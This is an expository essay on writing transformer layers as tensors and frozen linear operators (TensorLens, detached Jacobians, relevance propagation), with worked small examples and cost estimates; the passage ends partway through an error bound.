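# Transformer layers as tensors acting on the vectorised input: what this shows about a network's input-output map without running it

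## The question and the algebra it needs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It turns a text into an array of numbers, passes the array through a stack of layers, and ends with a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can repeat this arithmetic exactly without understanding it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the trained weights into a description that a person can follow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

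Much of this work consists of running the network on many texts and recording what happens inside. Linear algebra suggests a shortcut. If each layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, even a network of ninety-six layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, the product of the layers' matrices. The essay *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* points out that, for simple networks without nonlinear steps, one can compute this product before seeing any input.

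The hope is that the same method works for transformers if matrices are replaced with tensors, which are arrays that can have more than two indices. If every layer is written as a tensor acting on the input, multiplying the tensors together should give the network's input-output map as a table. One could then check whether the third word of a sentence affects what the network computes at the ninth by looking up the entries for that pair of words, without testing different sentences.

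Taken literally, this fails for any ordinary transformer. Some of its steps are nonlinear, and a nonlinear step cannot be computed until the actual input has gone through everything before it, so there is no single product to work out in advance. How much of the idea still works depends on what one holds constant or builds differently. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, finds only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse this kind of structure for its own sake.

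### The parts of a transformer

The text is first split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector, which in this model has 768 numbers, or channels. For a text of L tokens with D channels each, the result is an L × D matrix X with one row per token. At the network's output, an unembedding matrix turns each row into a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

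Each layer in between computes an output from the current token vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth the running total is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This total is called the residual stream. Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate.

An attention layer moves content between tokens. It has several heads (twelve in the small GPT-2) that work in parallel, and the output of each head is the matrix product AXB. Here A is an L × L matrix, the attention pattern, whose row i lists how much each token contributes to token i. B, usually called the OV matrix, is a D × D product of two weight matrices. It determines what content the head moves and which channels that content arrives in. The head computes A from X, using another product of weight matrices, the QK matrix, to score each pair of tokens. Softmax then exponentiates every score and divides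 it by its row's total, so that each row consists of positive numbers that sum to one. In models that predict the next token, a mask also blocks attention to later tokens, so A has zeros above the diagonal.

A feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), acts on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get a vector that is typically four times as long, then applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry. A second weight matrix maps the result back to D channels. Normalisation also acts on each token separately. It subtracts the mean of the token's channels, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each channel by a learned factor. This keeps the numbers in a range that makes the network easier to train.

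So the trouble sits in three places. The attention pattern depends on X and then multiplies X. Normalisation divides each token's vector by a quantity that depends on the same vector. And the activation function is nonlinear by design. Everything else is multiplication by weights and addition. (Many layers also add constants, or biases, but one can absorb these into the weights by giving every token an extra channel that always equals 1.)

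### Tensors, contraction and unfolding

A tensor here is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of indices needed to pick out an entry. A vector has order 1 and a matrix order 2. Contraction multiplies two tensors by pairing an index of one with an index of the same length in the other, multiplying the matching entries, and summing over the paired index. Matrix multiplication, C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj, is contraction over one pair of indices. In general, contracting tensors of order N and M over K pairs of indices leaves a tensor of order N + M − 2K (Tarasov et al.).

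That formula settles what kind of tensor a transformer layer needs. The input X has order 2 and so does the output Y. A linear map from one to the other must use up both indices of X and supply two new ones, so it has order 4, since 4 + 2 − 2·2 = 2. Written out:

Y_ic = Σ_j Σ_d T_icjd X_jd

The entry T_icjd is the weight with which channel d of input token j enters channel c of output token i. For a given i and j, the entries form a D × D slice that contains all the weights from token j to token i, where an attention pattern has a single number. For this reason, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *TensorLens* that no single matrix of token-to-token weights can represent a whole transformer. Attention mixes tokens and feed-forward layers mix channels, so an operator that covers both needs token and channel indices.

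Arrays with four indices are awkward to work with. Unfolding avoids them by merging indices to rearrange a tensor into a matrix, without changing the values of its entries. Merging i and c into one row index and j and d into one column index turns T into an LD × LD matrix. Stacking the columns of X gives a vector of length LD, written vec(X), and the double sum above becomes the product of this matrix and vec(X). Applying one layer's tensor after another's then means multiplying their unfolded matrices, which is the multiplication that the original hope relies on.

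The unfolded matrix is very large, though. For GPT-2 small with a full-length text, vec(X) has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 entries and the matrix has about 618 billion. In practice, people compute a slice of it or keep it as a product of smaller factors.

### The Kronecker product and a case to check by hand

An attention head multiplies X from both sides, by A on the left and B on the right. To turn this into a single matrix acting on vec(X) one needs the Kronecker product. For two matrices P and Q, the product P ⊗ Q is the block matrix that has, in place of each entry of P, a copy of Q multiplied by that entry. The rule is then

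vec(AXB) = (Bᵀ ⊗ A) vec(X)

and the proof is short. Column k of AXB is the sum, over all l, of B_lk times A times column l of X. The block that leads from column l of the input to column k of the output is therefore B_lk A. Since B_lk stands in row k and column l of Bᵀ, the matrix with these blocks is Bᵀ ⊗ A.

Let X = [[1,2],[3,4]] represent two tokens with two channels each, so the first token is (1,2) and the second is (3,4). Let A = [[1,0],[0.5,0.5]], which keeps the first token and replaces the second with the average of both. Let B = [[0,1],[1,0]], which swaps the two channels. Ordinary matrix multiplication gives AX = [[1,2],[2,3]], and swapping the channels then gives AXB = [[2,1],[3,2]].

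For the other route, vec(X) = (1,3,2,4), because the columns go on top of one another. The matrix Bᵀ ⊗ A, with labels for the outputs on the left and the inputs along the top, looks like this:

| | token 1, channel 1 | token 2, channel 1 | token 1, channel 2 | token 2, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token 1, channel 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| token 2, channel 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| token 1, channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
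| token 2, channel 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying it by (1,3,2,4) gives (2,3,1,2), and that is [[2,1],[3,2]] with its columns stacked. The two routes agree.

This is the table of the original hope, in miniature. From its second row one can see that channel 1 of the second output token is half of channel 2 of the first token plus half of channel 2 of the second, and that channel 1 of the input plays no part in it. Composition works too. For two heads in a row, with no residual addition between them, the Kronecker factors multiply separately:

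(B₂ᵀ ⊗ A₂)(B₁ᵀ ⊗ A₁) = (B₁B₂)ᵀ ⊗ (A₂A₁)

If both heads have the A and B of the example, the two channel swaps cancel, and A₂A₁ = [[1,0],[0.75,0.25]]. After two steps, the second token is three quarters the first token and one quarter its original value. A full attention layer is a sum of Kronecker products, one per head, so it is usually not a single Kronecker product.

Papers differ in the order in which they write the factors. The rule above treats tokens as rows and stacks columns, as Atad and colleagues do. Elhage and colleagues write the same head as A ⊗ W_O W_V, with the token-mixing factor first, which corresponds to stacking X row by row, one token after another. They also multiply each token's vector by weights from the left, so their W_O W_V takes the place of Bᵀ. In the example, stacking by rows would give the input (1,2,3,4) and the output (2,1,3,2), which are the same numbers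 as with column stacking but in a different order.

### Three senses of "without running it"

The swap in the small table comes from B, a product of weights that stays the same for every text, while the halves come from A, which in a real head is the output of a softmax that depends on X. (The first row of A is fixed, because the mask lets the first token attend only to itself.) With another text, the halves might become 0.9 and 0.1, but the swap would remain. Filling in the table therefore requires running at least part of the network, so "without running it" needs some qualification.

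Analysing a network without running it, in the strict sense, means using its weights and making no forward pass (one run of the network on one input). The results of such a weights-only analysis of a component hold for all inputs to that component, including those nobody thought of trying. This matters most when someone may have hidden a behaviour in the network. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing two networks on sampled inputs can miss a backdoor, a planted behaviour that only particular inputs trigger.

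A looser sense of "without running it" permits one forward pass to obtain the attention patterns and other input-dependent quantities. With these held constant, the network becomes a linear operator that the analyst can study without running the network again. However, this operator is specific to that input and may describe the network poorly on others.

In the loosest sense of "without running it", the analyst first runs the network over a whole dataset, records the activations (the intermediate numbers), and then studies the recording. Much interpretability work proceeds this way, so it is the natural comparison for the tensor methods. According to *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, such work can extract features from activations but generally cannot explain how an MLP's weights construct them.

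People who describe a transformer as a tensor may mean any of three objects, whose properties are easy to confuse. The first is the frozen operator, of which TensorLens is one version. It is the linear operator obtained by holding a standard transformer's attention patterns, normalisation scales and activation gates (the ratio of each activation function's output to its input) at their values for one input, so it requires one forward pass. The second is the set of weights-only linear pieces, which are products of weight matrices in a standard transformer, such as each head's OV and QK matrices. These require no forward pass, but they leave out the nonlinear steps that connect them. The third is the fixed polynomial tensor, which also requires no forward pass. It can represent an entire network, provided that the network was built and trained with components such as bilinear layers, which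 multiply two linear maps of their input elementwise and have no other nonlinearity.

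## How each part of a transformer becomes a tensor

The frozen operator covers every part of a standard transformer, but building it requires one forward pass. Atad and colleagues build the operator one component at a time in TensorLens, which they released as a preprint in January 2026 and published in the proceedings of the ACL conference on computational linguistics that July.

When the attention patterns, normalisation scales and activation gates are held constant, only multiplications by constants remain. The rule vec(AXB) = (Bᵀ ⊗ A) vec(X) turns these into LD × LD matrices, the unfolded component tensors written below as 𝒜, ℒ and ℳ. Biases come later because they complicate the formulas without changing the tensors' form.

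### Attention

A head computes A_h X B_h, where A_h is its attention pattern and B_h = W_V W_O is its OV matrix. The layer adds up its heads, so its tensor is

𝒜 = Σ_h B_hᵀ ⊗ A_h

The matrices B_h are products of weights, while the patterns A_h come from the forward pass. Channel d of token j enters channel c of token i with weight Σ_h A_h[i,j] · B_h[d,c]. In the small GPT-2, the D × D slice from one token to another is therefore a mixture of the same twelve matrices for any text and any pair of tokens, and the text only determines how much of each matrix is included.

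The QK matrix does not appear in 𝒜 because it is used only to compute A_h, which is a constant in 𝒜.

### Normalisation

Most of layer normalisation is already linear. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying X from the right by C = I − 11ᵀ/D, a matrix with 1 − 1/D on its diagonal and −1/D everywhere else, which is the same in every model with D channels. The learned factors γ form a diagonal matrix of weights. Only the division by the standard deviation σ depends on the text, and it multiplies X from the left by a diagonal matrix with one number per token:

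LN(X) = diag(1/σ) X C diag(γ)

ℒ = (C diag(γ))ᵀ ⊗ diag(1/σ)

The left factor of ℒ is fixed and the right factor comes from the forward pass. Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and σ includes it. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler version with no centring step, so C drops out. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) handles RMSNorm in the same way, fixing the denominator at its value for the given text and letting the numerator vary.

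### The feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer computes φ(XM₁)M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are its weight matrices and φ is the activation function. The two multiplications are easy. For φ, Atad and colleagues use the identity

φ(z) = (φ(z)/z) · z

and treat the ratio φ(z)/z as a constant gate. With ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the gate is 1 or 0. With GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, the gate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so it climbs gradually from 0 to 1. At z = 0 the ratio is 0/0, but both functions output zero there, and any finite gate gives the right product. A function such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at zero, has no gate that would work at that point.

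If Z = XM₁, the gates form a table of L × 4D numbers, one for each token and hidden unit. Placing them on the diagonal of a large matrix Ψ = diag(vec(φ(Z)/Z)) gives

ℳ = (M₂ᵀ ⊗ I_L) Ψ (M₁ᵀ ⊗ I_L)

where I_L is the L × L identity matrix. The outer factors contain only weights and Ψ contains only numbers from the forward pass. The factors I_L are there because the layer processes each token separately. For token i, whose gates form a vector g_i, the whole layer reduces to the D × D matrix M₂ᵀ diag(g_i) M₁ᵀ. The ratio φ(z)/z is one way among several to make the activation linear at a given input, and Atad and colleagues say that they chose it for simplicity.

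### From components to the whole model

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer's tensor is 𝒢, the layer and its skip connection together have the tensor 𝒢 + I, where I is the LD × LD identity matrix. Adding I requires neither weights nor a forward pass.

In the original transformer design, which BERT also follows, each block applies attention, adds the skip connection, normalises, applies the feed-forward layer, adds the second skip connection and normalises again. Since matrices act from right to left, the block's tensor is

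𝒯 = ℒ₂ (ℳ + I) ℒ₁ (𝒜 + I)

GPT-2 and most later language models normalise the input of each layer instead and leave the residual stream alone. This pre-normalisation form is

𝒯 = (I + ℳℒ₂)(I + 𝒜ℒ₁)

and multiplying it out gives I + 𝒜ℒ₁ + ℳℒ₂ + ℳℒ₂𝒜ℒ₁. The terms correspond to the ways through the block: past both layers, through attention only, through the feed-forward layer only, or through one and then the other. The lone I means that each token's vector also reaches the next block unchanged. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives the same expansion for true Jacobians of pre-normalised attention layers, and there too the identity term survives any number of layers. In the older design it does not, because ℒ₁ and ℒ₂ multiply the skip path along with everything else, and the original embedding gets rescaled twice in every block.

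Other ways of connecting the layers change the block tensor only slightly. Pythia and Phi, two families of language models that Atad and colleagues tested, feed the same input to the attention and feed-forward layers and add both outputs to the residual stream. Their block tensor is I + 𝒜ℒ₁ + ℳℒ₂. It lacks the fourth term of a sequential block because the feed-forward layer cannot use the information that attention moves between tokens in the same block.

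Some newer designs also alter the skip connection by using hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams in parallel and mix them at each layer. In *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026), the skip term of a block with frozen gates is the Kronecker product of a mixing matrix and an identity matrix. The mixing matrix is one of the frozen quantities, so in these models even the skip term can't be determined without a forward pass.

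The tensor of a model with N blocks is the product 𝒯ᴺ ⋯ 𝒯² 𝒯¹, with the first block on the right. The product can also include the embedding and unembedding matrices at its ends, as weight factors of the form Eᵀ ⊗ I_L. Multiplying only some of the layers, or keeping only some of the heads, gives the operator for that part of the model.

For one layer of the small GPT-2 and a text of 128 tokens, the ingredients are as follows:

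| Part | Component tensor | From the weights | From the forward pass | Numbers from the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Σ_h B_hᵀ ⊗ A_h | B_h | A_h | 99,072 |
| Two normalisations | (C diag(γ))ᵀ ⊗ diag(1/σ) | γ | σ | 256 |
| Feed-forward layer | (M₂ᵀ ⊗ I_L) Ψ (M₁ᵀ ⊗ I_L) | M₁, M₂ | Ψ | 393,216 |
| Skip connections | I | none | none | 0 |

Most of the input-dependent numbers are activation gates, and the total over twelve layers is about 5.9 million. The count for attention excludes the entries that the mask sets to zero.

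These numbers exist only once a text has gone through the network, so the full composed tensor of a standard transformer cannot be found from the weights alone. Part of it can be found this way if the model predicts the next token. The mask in such a model puts zeros in the same places in every attention pattern, and no other component moves information between tokens. Products of such tensors keep those zeros, so the slices from later tokens to earlier ones are zero for every text. For all other pairs of tokens, the influence of one on the other cannot be found from the weights of an ordinary transformer alone.

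It is also possible to see where the weights stop multiplying together neatly. Kronecker factors multiply separately, as they did for two heads in a row, and *Kronecker Product Attention* (2026) calls this rule the mixed-product identity. Applied to a normalisation followed by attention, it gives

𝒜ℒ₁ = Σ_h (C diag(γ) B_h)ᵀ ⊗ A_h diag(1/σ)

The left factor contains all the weights, and the right factor contains all the numbers from the forward pass. In a network made only of attention, normalisation and skip connections, every path keeps this separation, however many layers it crosses. The feed-forward layer breaks it, because Ψ has a separate gate for every combination of token and hidden unit. Such a matrix is a single Kronecker product only if each gate equals a number for the token times a number for the unit, and there is no reason to expect that. Ψ therefore stays between M₁ and M₂,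 and the weights on its two sides cannot be combined until the gates are known.

### The small example, continued

In the earlier example, the head turns X = [[1,2],[3,4]] into [[2,1],[3,2]]. A skip connection adds X to this output, which gives [[3,3],[6,6]]. The tensor for this step is the table from before with 1 added to each diagonal entry.

Next comes a feed-forward layer with a single hidden unit. It reads channel 1, subtracts 5, applies ReLU and adds the result to channel 2. For the first token the unit gets 3 − 5 = −2, so its gate is 0. For the second it gets 6 − 5 = 1, so its gate is 1. With the second skip connection, the final output is [[3,3],[6,7]]. (The example has no normalisation, because with only two channels, centring and scaling would reduce every token to (1,−1), (−1,1) or zeros.)

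The matrix ℳ has just one nonzero entry, a 1 that leads from channel 1 of the second token to channel 2 of the same token. Multiplying (ℳ + I) by (𝒜 + I) gives the tensor of the whole block. The last column holds the constant that comes from subtracting 5:

| | token 1, channel 1 | token 2, channel 1 | token 1, channel 2 | token 2, channel 2 | constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token 1, channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
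| token 2, channel 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| token 1, channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| token 2, channel 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −5 |

For the input (1,3,2,4), the bottom row gives 0.5 + 4.5 + 1 + 6 − 5 = 7, as expected. The 1.5 under "token 2, channel 1" is the sum of 0.5 through the attention head and 1 through the hidden unit.

Suppose the second token were (1,1) instead of (3,4) and the attention pattern stayed the same. After attention and the skip connection, its first channel would be 2.5, so the hidden unit's input would be −2.5 and its gate would close. The bottom row of the table would then be 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, with a constant of 0. The table therefore depends on the input even when the weights and the attention pattern are fixed.

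### Carrying the biases through

The −5 in the example is a bias, and real models have many. With biases, each component is an affine map, which multiplies vec(X) by a matrix and adds a constant vector. *OMENN* (2024), an earlier method that summarises a network in one matrix, uses this form for fully connected, attention and activation layers, and also uses stacked columns and Kronecker products.

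In attention, the biases of the queries and keys only affect the pattern A_h. The value bias of each head is the same for all tokens, and since every row of A_h sums to one, averaging over tokens leaves it as it was. The layer as a whole therefore adds a constant a to every token, equal to the output bias plus the sum over heads of each value bias times W_O. It depends on weights alone. (The preprint's expression for this constant omits the sum over heads.) Normalisation adds a learned vector β. The feed-forward layer adds its output bias b₂ and also whatever part of its inner bias b₁ the gates let through:

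f = vec(b₂) + (M₂ᵀ ⊗ I_L) Ψ vec(b₁)

where both biases repeat for every token. The gates now have to come from Z = XM₁ + b₁, bias included. Unlike a, the constant f depends on the text.

To find the constant of a whole block in the original design, one can follow x = vec(X) through it, writing a and β for the stacked vectors as well. After attention and its skip connection the stream is (𝒜 + I)x + a. The first normalisation multiplies all of this by ℒ₁ and adds β₁. The feed-forward layer and its skip connection then multiply everything so far, constants included, by (ℳ + I) and add f. After the second normalisation, the part that does not multiply x is

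b_block = β₂ + ℒ₂ [ f + (ℳ + I)(β₁ + ℒ₁a) ]

The appendix of the preprint by Atad and colleagues has ℳ where this formula has (ℳ + I). Omitting I cannot be right, because the skip connection copies earlier biases forward along with everything else.

In the small example, suppose the attention layer also adds 1 to channel 1 of both tokens. The stream after attention is then [[4,3],[7,6]], the hidden unit gets −1 and 2, its gates stay the same, and the output is [[4,3],[7,8]]. Without normalisation, the formula for the constant reduces to f + (ℳ + I)a. In stacked order, f = (0,0,0,−5) and a = (1,1,0,0), so the constant is (1,1,0,−4). Adding the matrix part, (3,6,3,12), gives the correct output, (4,7,3,8). With ℳ alone, the constant would be (0,0,0,−4) and the output [[3,3],[6,8]], which includes the bias's effect through the hidden unit but omits the bias itself from channel 1.

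For a pre-normalised block the same bookkeeping gives

b_block = f + ℳβ₂ + (I + ℳℒ₂)(a + 𝒜β₁)

and across blocks, the constant accumulated so far goes through each new block like any other content:

b_total(n) = 𝒯ⁿ b_total(n−1) + b_block(n), starting from b_total(0) = 0

Although the bias parameters are fixed, b_total varies with the text because later blocks multiply earlier biases by that text's attention patterns, scales and gates. A programmer can also compute b_total without the recursion, by subtracting 𝒯 vec(X) from the network's actual output, so the slip in the printed formula need not have affected any computed result. Atad and colleagues leave out the biases when they use the tensor to rank tokens by relevance, and include them when they use it to predict the model's answers.

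### What the tensor costs, and two ways around it

For 128 tokens and 768 channels, LD is 98,304, and the full tensor has 98,304² entries, or about 9.7 billion. At four bytes each, they take up 39 GB, and a single block involves several matrices of this size. Multiplying two of them the ordinary way takes about 950 trillion multiplications. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory. Pythia-1B, one of the larger models that Atad and colleagues tested, has 2,048 channels, so its full tensor for 128 tokens would take up about 275 GB.

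Almost all of the tensor's 9.7 billion entries are redundant, because they are all determined by the roughly 85 million weights in the small GPT-2's layers together with 5.9 million numbers from the forward pass. It is therefore better not to write the tensor out, and many questions need only a small part of it. Next-word prediction, for example, uses the last token's output vector. The slice for that position has 768 × 128 × 768 entries, about 75 million, and fits in 0.3 GB.

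To compute such a slice, Atad and colleagues first run the network normally on the text and save the attention patterns, normalisation scales and activation gates. They then patch the network, so that it uses the saved values instead of computing new ones. The patched network is an affine function of its input, and the matrix of partial derivatives of an affine function is simply the matrix that it multiplies by. The Jacobian of the patched network is therefore exactly 𝒯. (The Jacobian of the original network is a different matrix, since there a change in the input would also change the patterns, scales and gates.)

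Standard software for training neural networks can compute these derivatives without building the LD × LD matrices. One backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, returns the derivatives of one output number with respect to all 98,304 input numbers, which is one row of the unfolded tensor. The slice for one position takes 768 passes, which can run in batches. Computing the derivatives of the score for one possible next word takes only one pass.

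The other shortcut, which needs no derivatives, is to feed the patched network a unit matrix, an input that is zero except for a 1 at one channel of one token. Multiplying a matrix by a vector with a single 1 picks out a column, so the network's output is one column of the unfolded tensor. If the patched network has biases, the column is that output minus the output for an all-zero input.

In the small example, the attention head turns a 1 at channel 1 of the second token into 0.5 at channel 2 of that token. The skip connection adds the original 1 back, and the hidden unit, with its saved gate of 1 and without its bias, adds another 1 to channel 2. The output is [[0,0],[1,1.5]], and stacking its columns gives (0,1,0,1.5), the second column of the table. Without the patch, the network would have computed 1 − 5 = −4 for the hidden unit, closed its gate and returned a column from a different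 table.

Repeating this for every channel of every token takes LD = 98,304 forward passes and yields the full tensor. Each pass produces one column, which the program can move off the graphics processor before computing the next, so the main limit becomes computing time rather than the processor's memory. Computing the influence of one input token on all the others takes 768 passes. Even with these savings, Atad and colleagues limited their experiments to models of about a billion parameters and texts of moderate length.

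## An operator computed at one input: what is exact and what is a choice

If the software is correct, multiplying the frozen operator for a text by that text's embeddings and adding the constant from the biases gives the network's own output, up to rounding. Papers call the operator exact because of this agreement, but the agreement is a weaker property than "exact" suggests.

With 128 tokens in the small GPT-2, each row of the unfolded operator has 98,304 entries, but matching the network's output at one input gives only one equation for them, so many matrices fit. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) sends x to y, regardless of how the network computed y. In the running example, the input is (1,3,2,4) and the output, in stacked order, is (3,6,3,7). Since xᵀx = 30, the first row of this matrix is (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the correct first output entry,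 3. But the 0.3 and 0.4 multiply entries of the second token, which the mask prevents from affecting the first token's output.

Exactness at one input therefore can't distinguish the frozen operator from this useless matrix. The frozen operator is informative because its construction follows the network's operations one at a time and preserves the zeros that the mask creates. Its agreement with the network's output confirms that the construction didn't drop a term.

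### The detached Jacobian

Golden ran this check on much larger models than those in TensorLens. His operator, the detached Jacobian, is named after the detach operation in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. PyTorch treats a detached quantity as a constant when computing derivatives, which has the same effect as patching the network in TensorLens.

Besides the denominator of each normalisation, Golden detaches the output of the softmax, so in attention the derivative reaches the input only through the values. The feed-forward layers of Llama 3 need more care because they use SwiGLU, which multiplies two branches:

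SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊙ Zx, where Swish(u) = u · sigmoid(u)

Here W and Z are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Golden detaches all of Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary. For a plain GELU or Swish, he lets the factor z vary and detaches the rest, which gives the same gate φ(z)/z as in TensorLens.

The result is one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the products gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 × 3,072. The sum needs no constant term because the method relies on linear layers without biases.

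Golden tested the reconstruction on the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", using models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B with its weights compressed to four bits. The relative error (the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output) was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the revised version in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, as expected if rounding were its only source. If the reconstruction were only approximate, the error would stop shrinking at some point.

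As a baseline, Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian J(x) by the same input x, and the result was far from the output f(x). They differ because a tangent generally has a constant term as well as a slope, and the baseline left the constant out. With the constant f(x) − J(x)x added, the ordinary Jacobian also reproduces the output exactly at x.

The baseline does show that a transformer lacks a property of some simpler networks. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and for such functions J(x)x equals f(x) with no constant. Golden took the idea from work on image denoisers of this type. In RMSNorm, doubling a token's vector also doubles the denominator, so the output stays almost exactly the same. A small step along x barely changes the output, which makes J(x)x close to zero, but RMSNorm's frozen operator multiplied by the same x gives the full output.

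### Same value, different slope

The function f(x) = x² at x = 3 shows how the two operators differ. Writing x² as x · x and freezing one factor at 3 gives the frozen map 3x. The tangent, which uses the true derivative, is 6x − 9. Both give 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1 the frozen map gives 9.3 and the tangent 9.6, while the true value is 9.61.

The frozen map has the wrong slope, so its error shrinks only in proportion to the step. At 3.01, where the step is one tenth as long, its error falls from 0.31 to 0.0301, about tenfold. The tangent's error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a hundredfold.

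The same happens in any network that one writes as f(x) = A(x)x, where A(x) is the frozen operator at x. By the product rule, a small change dx in the input changes the output by

df = A(x) dx + (dA) x

The frozen operator gives only the first term, because freezing sets dA to zero. For x² the two terms are equal, so the frozen map has half the true slope.

The change predicted by the frozen map can even have the wrong sign. GELU, for example, dips below zero. At z = −1 its value is −0.159 and the gate is 0.159, so the frozen map predicts that raising z to −0.9 will raise the output to −0.143. The output actually falls to −0.166.

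Golden writes that the reconstruction holds only at the input where he computed it and fails in its neighbourhood, and the revised paper calls the model "pointwise" linear, as opposed to piecewise linear. (The first version had "Locally Linear" in its title.) He attributes the failure to the network's strong nonlinearity. That is part of the explanation, but the frozen map has the wrong slope even for x², which is a very mild nonlinearity. Strong curvature would make the tangent inaccurate away from that input too, but the frozen operator has a further error because freezing removes part of the derivative.

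The Jacobian is therefore the better operator for predicting the effect of a small change in the embeddings. The frozen operator divides the output the network produced into contributions from the input tokens, with only the biases left over. There may be more than one way to make that division.

### Dividing the credit for a product

The function f = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at the point (2,3). To turn f into a linear map, we have to hold part of it fixed, and the formula doesn't determine which part.

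| What one freezes | Linear map | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Value at (2.2, 3) | Value at (2, 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 3x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6.6 | 6 |
| x₁ | 2x₂ | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| each in turn, then average | 1.5x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

All of these maps give exactly 6 at (2,3), and so does any other weighted average of the top two, so checking them at that input gives no reason to prefer one over another. The true value in both of the last columns is 6.6.

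Transformers contain many such products. In SwiGLU both branches depend on the input, and Golden's choice gives all the credit to Zx and none to Wx. Suppose that for one hidden unit Wx gives u = 2 and Zx gives v = 3, so the unit's output is Swish(2) · 3 ≈ 5.28, and that attention in an earlier layer brought the content behind u from one word and the content behind v from another. Golden's choice attributes the full 5.28 to the word behind v. Freezing v and sigmoid(u) instead is just as exact but attributes all of it to the word behind u, so an analyst who wants to know which word influenced the prediction would get opposite answers from two correct programs.

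When a feed-forward layer multiplies Swish(u) by a second branch v, the gate φ(z)/z in TensorLens turns Swish(u) into a constant times u. But u still multiplies v, so one of them has to be frozen as well. TensorLens gives formulas only for feed-forward layers without a second branch, so it leaves open which one to freeze.

Attention multiplies an attention pattern by values. TensorLens and the detached Jacobian both treat the pattern as fixed and attribute the output to the values. This convention predates both and comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that distribute one output score backwards through the network. At a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its term in the sum. Products need a separate rule, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights and the normalisation's scale as constants. It notes that this is equivalent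 to detaching them and multiplying the gradient by the input. The resulting rules are known as CP-LRP.

A later variant, AttnLRP, divides the credit for a product equally between its two factors. The attention pattern's half passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), software can implement these rules too as a gradient times the input, by changing only the product, normalisation and activation layers. Relevance scores are thus closely related to frozen operators, but relevance propagation computes the contributions to one score under its own choice of rules, while a frozen operator contains the coefficients for every output.

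Relevance scores from equal shares depend on the order of multiplication, so equal sharing is not a neutral choice. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for x₁x₂x₃ at (2,3,4), where the output is 24. If the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The function and its derivatives are the same in both cases. The paper reports the same effect in small image classifiers whose attention has no softmax, where (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal but give different relevance scores.

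You et al. also compared the two conventions in BERT, on two sets of film reviews. They checked each against leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and measures the change in the output. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, and freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, sharing the credit with the attention pattern could work better. AttnLRP also scores higher than CP-LRP on insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove inputs in order of relevance. So experiments can show which convention better predicts a given kind of change, but the ranking depends on which kind is tested.

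Leave-one-out can't supply the correct shares either. In x₁x₂ at (2,3), setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so each factor scores 6 and the scores add up to 12. No division of 6 into two parts can show that both factors were necessary for the whole output.

### The error bound for TensorLens

Atad and colleagues do offer a guarantee for inputs other than X. Their Proposition 1 bounds the error of the operator 𝒯, computed at X, when someone applies it to a changed input X + ε. With F for the network and the bias constant included in the operator's output, it reads

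‖𝒯(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖𝒯‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

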